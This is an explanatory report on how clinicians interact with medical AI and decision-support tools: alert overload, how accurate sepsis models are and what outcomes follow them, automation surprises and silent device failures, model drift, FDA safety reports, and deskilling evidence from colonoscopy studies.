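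A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement. A doctor may know something that the record doesn't contain in a form the software can use, or the patient may have taken the two flagged drugs together for years without trouble. If only 10 of 100 alerts matter, a perfect prescriber would override 90. A prescriber who dismissed 90 at random would have the same override rate but would miss, on average, nine of the 10 that mattered. The override rate alone is therefore of limited use as a safety indicator.

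Distinguishing appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones requires someone to review the individual cases. In one review of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, experts judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor they found to be associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that appeared at the same time. This finding supports the overload explanation more directly than an override rate does, because it concerns mistakes rather than all overrides.

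Ancker and colleagues did not review individual alerts, so some of the differences they found are hard to interpret. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for patient complexity. The nurse practitioners may have been more careful, or they may have deferred to the software because they had less training in pharmacology. Both groups still rejected about 99% or more of the alerts.

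### The second version of the Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses a current clinical definition of sepsis and that hospitals can train on their own past patients. The best evidence on its accuracy comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The study set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of the septic patients before they met the definition. The last column of the table is calculated from the predictive value.

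| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 4.0 |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four sites. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. The new version's area under the curve was highest at MetroHealth, at 0.92, but its flags were less likely to be correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

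The table counts each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the score can cross the threshold many times during a stay. If every score above the threshold raised an alert, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Blocking further alerts for eight hours after the first would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but would not make any single alert more likely to be right.

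The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, although staff may well have recognised many of them without help. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so the figures also omit untreated patients, for whom a warning would matter most.

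As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Better accuracy does not guarantee that clinicians will use a system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. The study covered 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the system and a parallel unit did not. Yesil does not describe the allocation as random. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

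Doctors' use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds that a doctor would open it dropped by 28% with each hour of a shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, but the number of people waiting and how much a doctor already knows about the patients also change over a shift. Doctors were about three times as likely to use the system for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing where it was worth the effort. The decline over the four weeks could reflect doctors learning where the system was worth using, or novelty wearing off.

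False alarms can't explain much of this, since the sampled advice was nearly always sound. SHAKED also differed from an alarm in that doctors had to open it. They can ignore such a tool just by forgetting about it, whereas ignoring an alarm takes at least a click.

### Systems followed by fewer deaths

Some hospitals have had better results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Most hospitals introduce alerts without randomisation, so the effect of the alerts is hard to separate from that of other improvements in care, which often arrive at the same time. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one of the few randomised trials, in which a Thai hospital gave antibiotics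 within an hour to 68% of septic patients with a machine-learning alert and to about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics may save lives, but the speed of treatment is not a direct measure of survival.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is the most prominent success. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, about 67 per 1,000. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and did so within an hour for 53%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. At the clinicians' request, the version used at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which reduces false alarms but gives less early warning.

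Adams and colleagues studied more than 590,000 visits and found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study was observational, although the 2026 commentary calls it a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result concerns the effect of responding quickly, not of having TREWS. Alerts may go unanswered because the ward is short of staff, the symptoms are confusing or the patient is already dying, and each of these could raise mortality by itself. Statistical adjustment can correct for these factors only if the record contains them.

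The same problem is more obvious in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026). Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients with alerts within 24 hours, and 1.06% of that group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would presumably count among the rest, which would make responding look more effective than it is.

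A 2020 study in north-west London compared patients before and after the phased introduction of a digital sepsis alert, which applied fixed criteria to vital signs and blood tests. The researchers weighted the patients to make the two groups similar and found a 23% lower risk of death within 30 days with the alert.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether the result held more widely. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) examined the records of about 718,000 patients at four English hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. They projected each trust's earlier mortality trend forward and compared it with actual mortality after the change. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than projected.

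| Trust | What it introduced | Odds ratio for death after full adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sepsis screening on paper | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, locally adapted | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert using the 2020 study's algorithm | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic records without a sepsis alert | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

In the unadjusted data, mortality fell at all three trusts that introduced screening, including the one that used paper. A hospital that only compared deaths before and after its alert would probably have credited the software with part of a decline that was already under way. After full adjustment, only the alert at Trust C was still associated with a clear reduction. The study did not measure how staff responded to the alerts, so it can't explain why Trust C did better than Trust B.

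Hospitals in RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey group, use the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate for any reason. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee at the group's main hospital first reduced the number of unnecessary alerts, then set the highest risk category at a score of 60 or more. The committee also decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor.

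In 2026, Nahass and colleagues evaluated the system in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. Hospitals activated response teams in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

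This study also compared patients before and after a change. The odds of death fell by 24% when calculated from the raw percentages, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the fall came from differences between the patients. The hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to the record, and the researchers attribute the improvement to all the changes together.

Earlier attempts to notify response teams automatically had less certain results. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (2017) reports a fall in deaths from 22.0% to 17.3% among patients whose condition triggered a notification. That is almost the same fall as at RWJBarnabas, but with only 669 patients it could easily have been due to chance. In *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records*, automatic alerts on surgical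 wards raised response-team calls from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions, but hospital mortality stayed about the same.

### What the better systems had in common

Precision is one likely reason for the better results. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, about three times the predictive value of Epic's first model, although clinicians' judgments are a less strict test than a fixed definition. Before RWJBarnabas introduced its new system, nearly one in four high-risk patients there died, so a team called to such a patient would seldom consider the alert unnecessary.

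It also matters who receives the alert, because a bedside nurse has to break off from other patients to answer it, while a response team's job is to answer calls about deteriorating patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Duke's Sepsis Watch, whose alerts go to a nurse first. Someone still has to staff the team, but responding to alerts no longer competes so directly with the care of other patients.

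According to the 2026 commentary, a major reason for TREWS's better results appears to be that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it. TREWS and the Epic model also differed in training data, prediction target, setting and hospital support, which may have contributed. Sophisticated machine learning doesn't seem to be essential, since the London alert used fixed criteria.

None of these studies changed one feature at a time. To test whether it matters who receives an alert, a hospital could randomly assign each ward to one of two recipients, the response team or the bedside nurse, and keep the alerts identical.

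## Being surprised by what the system does

A clinician who reads or dismisses an alert usually assumes the system works as it did last month and covers the conditions it seems to cover. If either assumption is wrong, the clinician may find out only when a patient gets worse. Human-factors researchers call this kind of discovery an automation surprise. The standard account is *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), which grew out of research on airline cockpits.

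*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how such a surprise develops. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the autopilot changes its own mode because of sensor readings or how it interprets the pilot's input. The system is then set up to do something the pilot doesn't expect. Crews generally notice the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

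Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without being told to immediately beforehand, the user doesn't fully know how it behaves in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. In routine flying, most mismatches between what crews expected and what the system did had no serious consequences, because experienced crews worked around them.

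Researchers disagree about where the fault lies. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts looking for errors in one person's thinking with examining how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. Woods and Sarter favour the second approach. Designers told them that the equipment had "performed as designed" and blamed erratic pilots, but Woods and Sarter thought the designers were misreading failures in coordination.

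Woods and Sarter report similar patterns among doctors using computerised devices in critical care, but those studies date from the 1990s. Much of the case for applying the idea to AI decision support therefore rests on evidence from aviation and older devices. Users of decision support also have less to notice than pilots using an autopilot. Pilots can see the aircraft climb or turn, but when a program that flags scans stops working, the screen can look the same as when the program has found nothing wrong.

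### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how a device responds to the same input or measurement. Mode confusion occurs when the user thinks the device is in one mode but it is in another. Some ventilators, for example, adjust a patient's oxygen automatically. If that function switches off, a nurse has to adjust the oxygen, but a nurse who doesn't know the function is off won't do so.

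*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* reports that staff made fewer manual adjustments with an automated ventilator but heard more alarms, even though they were trained and experienced in using it. This may be because the automated mode has its own alarms, including one that sounds when the oxygen controller switches off. That alarm gives nurses feedback they need, but they have to notice it among all the others.

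Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate, can give too little feedback. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* attributes 15 of 70 adverse events to alarm failures, and in 10 of those no alarm sounded. Some pumps shut off during use without warning. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump*, a nurse who changed the screen brightness and pressed "OK" got no sign that the new setting had taken effect. The same lack of feedback after a change of dose could be dangerous.

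These studies document weak feedback but don't establish what users wrongly believed. A radiotherapy case reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to the cockpit pattern. Someone planning a treatment at home, on a laptop with a small screen, apparently clicked a software function by accident and moved the target area. The people who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place. The report mentions no harm to the patient.

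Most decision support has no modes in this sense, but rules that block repeat alerts are similar. If a hospital blocks further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first, a nurse who doesn't know about the block may take the lack of new alerts as a sign that the patient is improving.

### Silence read as "normal"

Software that looks for one condition can give the same result for a healthy patient as for a patient with a different disease. Some stroke software, for example, searches brain scans for a blockage in a large artery and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. The FDA warned in a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, that clinicians might not understand what these programs are for.

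The programs cannot rule out a blockage, and manufacturers may not have designed or tested them for every artery in the brain. A scan without a flag could therefore show a blockage in an artery the software does not assess. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a doctor who treats the missing flag as a negative result may lose time that matters in a stroke. The FDA based its warning on information from real-world use, though the letter does not describe individual patients or estimate how often the mistake happens.

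In better-documented cases, five users of a consumer heart monitor reported that it had displayed "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. The device detects certain irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, during which the rhythm can stay normal. The output may well have been correct each time, but the users took it as a sign that they were not having a heart attack. One of them had a completely blocked coronary artery and delayed seeking emergency care because the device "said nothing was wrong". The manufacturer pointed out that the labelling states that the device cannot detect heart attacks.

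Cardiologists would be unlikely to make that mistake, but they could make a similar one with software whose limits they have never read about. Some developers try to make their software distinguish "nothing found" from "cannot tell". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate.

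### Tools that stop without notice

A tool may also give no warning because it has stopped working. The Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and transmits abnormal rhythms for review. According to the FDA's warning letter to its manufacturer, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), each patch could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that, it stopped transmitting.

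The labelling did not tell doctors that this limit existed. When the patch neared or reached the limit, a small alert appeared on the patient's report, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. The company had known of complaints since at least 2019, and those the inspectors reviewed included two deaths and serious rhythm disturbances that were never reported to doctors. An FDA inspection record quotes a complaint about a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. The report of the episode arrived a week later, and the company's investigation found that the patch had reached its limit.

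Patients with the most frequent rhythm disturbances would reach the limit first, so the patch was most likely to stop sending reports for some of those who most needed monitoring. A doctor who stopped receiving reports could easily have taken that as good news. The company called the limit a design limitation, while the FDA objected that patches were reaching it more often than the design intended. The agency later cleared updates to the device, according to Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*.

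The patch's problem was in transmission, not in recognising rhythms. Simple rules in a hospital's record system can also fail unnoticed. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, describes a reminder to order yearly thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The reminder stopped appearing in 2009, and the hospital did not fix it until February 2013.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated several malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They concluded that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. One likely reason is that a missing alert annoys nobody, so it doesn't prompt the complaints that a false alert may. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) described nine more malfunctions at various organisations,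 including unnecessary and missing alerts.

### Updates that change behaviour

Many malfunctions begin with a change to another part of the hospital's software. When Wright, Hickman and colleagues surveyed chief medical informatics officers, only 7% said they had never experienced a malfunction (Healthcare IT News, *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*). Upgrades to the record software had caused malfunctions for 62%, changes to codes or data fields also for 62%, and rules that someone had accidentally switched on or off for 41%. The survey had only about 30 respondents and mainly concerned conventional decision support.

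Machine-learning models often draw on clinical records, so they are exposed to changes in those records. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that even a routine update can alter the definition of a variable that a model uses. If a laboratory starts storing a blood test under a new name, for example, a model that looks for the old name may treat the test as never done and calculate a different risk for the same patient. The screen that displays the score would look the same as before.

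A deliberate improvement can also surprise users. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression formula with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees. Nurses may have learned which patients set off false alarms under the old version, but they can't assume the same is true of the new one. Research on the new version has focused on its accuracy, and there is little direct evidence on how staff adjust to such a change.

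A possible case that has attracted more attention involves TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Acclarent added a machine-learning algorithm to it in 2021, when it had been on sale for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since.

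The increase does not prove that the AI caused the problems. Surgeons may have used the system more, or injured patients and their doctors may have become more likely to report problems. Two people who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when the events occurred.

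### The sepsis alert surge of 2020

A model's performance can drift when patients, data or medical practice change, even if nobody modifies the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of drift: covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, and concept drift, in which the same patient characteristics come to predict different outcomes. Finlayson and colleagues note, for example, that cholesterol-lowering statins have made some models of heart disease risk inaccurate.

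The COVID-19 pandemic may have caused both forms at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how often the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have flagged patients in four health systems. They applied the same threshold everywhere and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
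|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Six weeks later, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only from 9% to about 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, more false alarms or both.

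Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A model that had learned to associate fever with bacterial infection would tend to flag patients whose fever came from the coronavirus.

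That explanation is plausible, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the additional alerts may have flagged many dangerously ill patients. They point out that even an accurate alert might not have helped, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. The pause also stopped alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis, though the model's poor record before the pandemic suggests that the harm was modest.

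Michigan's nurses could notice the surge because they could feel that there were too many alerts without knowing any patient's final diagnosis. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more patients, there would have been fewer alerts, and the nurses would have had little reason to complain.

### Why one clinician can't see a gradual decline

Sánchez observes that clinicians meet alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how well a model's risk estimates match outcomes across a population. A standard sample-size calculation gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose that a tool used to be right in 95% of cases and is now right in 90%, which means that it makes twice as many mistakes. A clinician who wants to detect the decline accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (80% power). The number of cases needed is:

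n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much the results vary by luck, and the denominator is the size of the fall.

On average, the tool would make seven or eight mistakes in 150 cases before the decline and 15 after it. In 20 cases, it would make one before and two after, too small a difference for anyone to notice reliably. Even after the decline, the clinician would have a 39% chance of seeing no more than one mistake in 20 cases.

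All 150 cases need confirmed outcomes. A doctor who learns the final diagnosis of two such patients a week would need 75 weeks and would have to keep count throughout. The calculation also assumes that the doctor knows the tool's earlier accuracy exactly. A doctor who had to estimate it from experience would need about 340 cases from before the decline and another 340 from after it.

A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect when the disease is rare. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the clinician needs 150 patients who have the disease. If 6 women in 1,000 have a visible breast cancer, 150 cases would take 25,000 mammograms, or five years of reading at the NHS minimum of 5,000 a year. The clinician would also have to learn about every cancer that both they and the software had missed.

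Clinicians can notice larger or more regular failures much sooner. If accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, a handful of cases would raise suspicion, and a radiologist might spot that the mistakes all came from one new scanner. Finlayson and colleagues reasonably ask clinicians to report when their own judgement disagrees with a model's output. These reports are most useful if someone combines them. Fifty doctors who each learned the outcomes of two cases a week would collect 150 in a week and a half, which is one reason for hospitals to monitor models centrally.

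### Safety reports sent to the FDA

American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Researchers analysed 266 of these reports, covering 25 machine-learning devices from January 2015 to October 2021, and separated problems with the device from problems with how someone used it.

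| Main problem | Patient harmed | No harm to patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 33 (13%) | 215 | 248 |
| Use | 10 (56%) | 8 | 18 |

Problems of use were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). They included wrong settings, badly positioned patients and people consulting heart monitors during a heart attack. Few of the device problems concerned the AI itself. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly because of hardware faults, while algorithm errors were the main cause of only 25.

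The fourfold ratio applies to reported problems and may not hold for all problems. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but a clinician who picks a wrong setting and corrects it in time may see no reason to report the mistake. Manufacturers also submitted 241 of the 266 reports and have an interest in blaming the user. Several manufacturers wrote that a device had worked as designed, much as the aircraft designers had told Woods and Sarter.

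Newer analyses cover more reports but have made the database's weaknesses clearer. Babic and colleagues linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of those reports. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Some problems labelled as malfunctions were user errors, such as a patient using expired test strips. Only two reports concerned a hospital monitoring system that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, although such a failure could be fatal. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how often people use each device.

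*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 25% of 429 reports might have involved the AI and that 35% contained too little information to tell. According to Ground News, Reuters later counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices, at least 115 of which mentioned software or algorithm problems.

A 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, described by MedTech Dive, linked 182 recalls to 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Users may get little warning that their own errors can contribute to such problems, since *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported user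 error as a potential risk for only 4.3% of devices.

Gradual drift is the surprise least likely to appear in these counts. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device greatly overestimates the group's risk, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score can't tell that it is malfunctioning, because one in five such patients should be healthy even if the device works perfectly.

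## Losing skills, or never acquiring them

When an AI system drifts or stops working, patients depend on what their doctors can do without it. Bainbridge expected this ability to fade in people whose work a machine had taken over. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, attributed to reliance on a system. Researchers look for it by measuring unassisted performance, or how well clinicians do a task with the AI switched off. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals already record how often each doctor finds polyps.

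### Decay, reduced effort and failure to learn

Doctors who use AI could perform poorly without it for several reasons. Their skills may decay from lack of practice. For example, a doctor who seldom searches for polyps unaided may gradually get worse at recognising flat ones. Doctors who can still recognise a flat polyp may search less thoroughly because they are used to waiting for the software. Trainees may never learn the skill if the software does the part of the work that would have taught it.

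*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "never-skilling" for failing to learn a skill and "mis-skilling" for learning a false idea from wrong AI outputs. Studies of deskilling often don't distinguish decayed skill from reduced effort, though the two should look different once the AI is removed.

| Process | When unassisted performance suffers | After the AI is removed | If the doctor has a strong reason to try hard |
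|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Gradually, as the doctor misses practice | Starts low and recovers over many cases | Little change |
| Reduced effort | Soon after the AI arrives | Recovers quickly | Returns to its old level |
| Failure to learn | From the start, compared with colleagues trained without AI | Stays low until the doctor learns the skill | Little change |

A doctor who is making less effort might only need a reminder to search carefully. A doctor whose skill has declined needs practice, and one who never learned the skill needs teaching.

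### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the best-known evidence of deskilling in 2025. Zhou (2025) describes the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on live video. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

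The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who examine patients with a flexible camera) had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

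The six-point fall in adenoma detection could mean about 20% more cancers appearing between examinations. This estimate is based on research cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026), in which each additional percentage point of detection was associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of these cancers. It assumes that the higher detection caused the lower risk.

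The study had no comparison centre without AI, so any other change between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter, such as in staffing or the kinds of patients, would look like an effect of AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

Recorded changes in the patients don't explain the result. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73, and adjustment moved it further from 1. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. Zhou notes that the published paper does not make clear whether, once the AI was available, only chance determined which patients were examined without it. If doctors used the AI more often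 for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The researchers also did not report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter inspections would suggest hurry or reduced effort, while finding less in the same time would suggest lost skill. The 648 later examinations averaged only 34 per endoscopist, too few to show whether everyone got worse or a few people got much worse.

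*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth was similar to the drop in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is more reassuring, but it is based on only about 90 of these growths in the whole study.

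Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors are unlikely to have lost their skill. They had decades of experience, and would have had to lose a well-practised skill within three months while still doing many examinations without AI. Reduced effort is a more likely explanation. In a letter about the study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors start "looking for AI markings and not for polyps", citing an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when the software was on. But the experiment tracked gaze during assisted viewing, so it does not show that the habit persists once the software is off.

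### What happened after the AI was removed

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

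| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain comes largely from a change in who performed the examinations, since several doctors with low rates performed only 14 to 25 in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03.

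The result does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the software was removed was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The software also made no measurable difference to these doctors' performance while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

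Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results are compatible because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days. The effect may disappear once the software is permanently removed, as we would expect if the cause is reduced effort. But doctors in a longer Japanese study also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unassisted detection did not fall.

### Three years in Japan

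In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied one centre that installed adenoma-detection software in half of its endoscopy units and distributed patients equally between the rooms. They matched patients examined with and without AI on recorded characteristics. The matched sample contained 4,712 examinations from January 2021 to December 2023, half with AI and half without.

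They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows when a rate changes. In its simplest form:

new total = old total + (result − expected rate)

The result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not. With an expected rate of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level if the doctor's rate is 25%, rises if it is higher and falls if it is lower.

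Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI software arrived got better over time in examinations done without it. Those with lower rates did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software among its researchers. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Every doctor used AI for some patients, so nobody knows whether they would have improved more without it.

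In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Without AI, doctors had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths and makes them overlook dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could hold steady or rise while patients became less safe.

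Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely cause. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm and the adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells) averaged 10.3 mm, large enough that doctors should seldom need software to see them.

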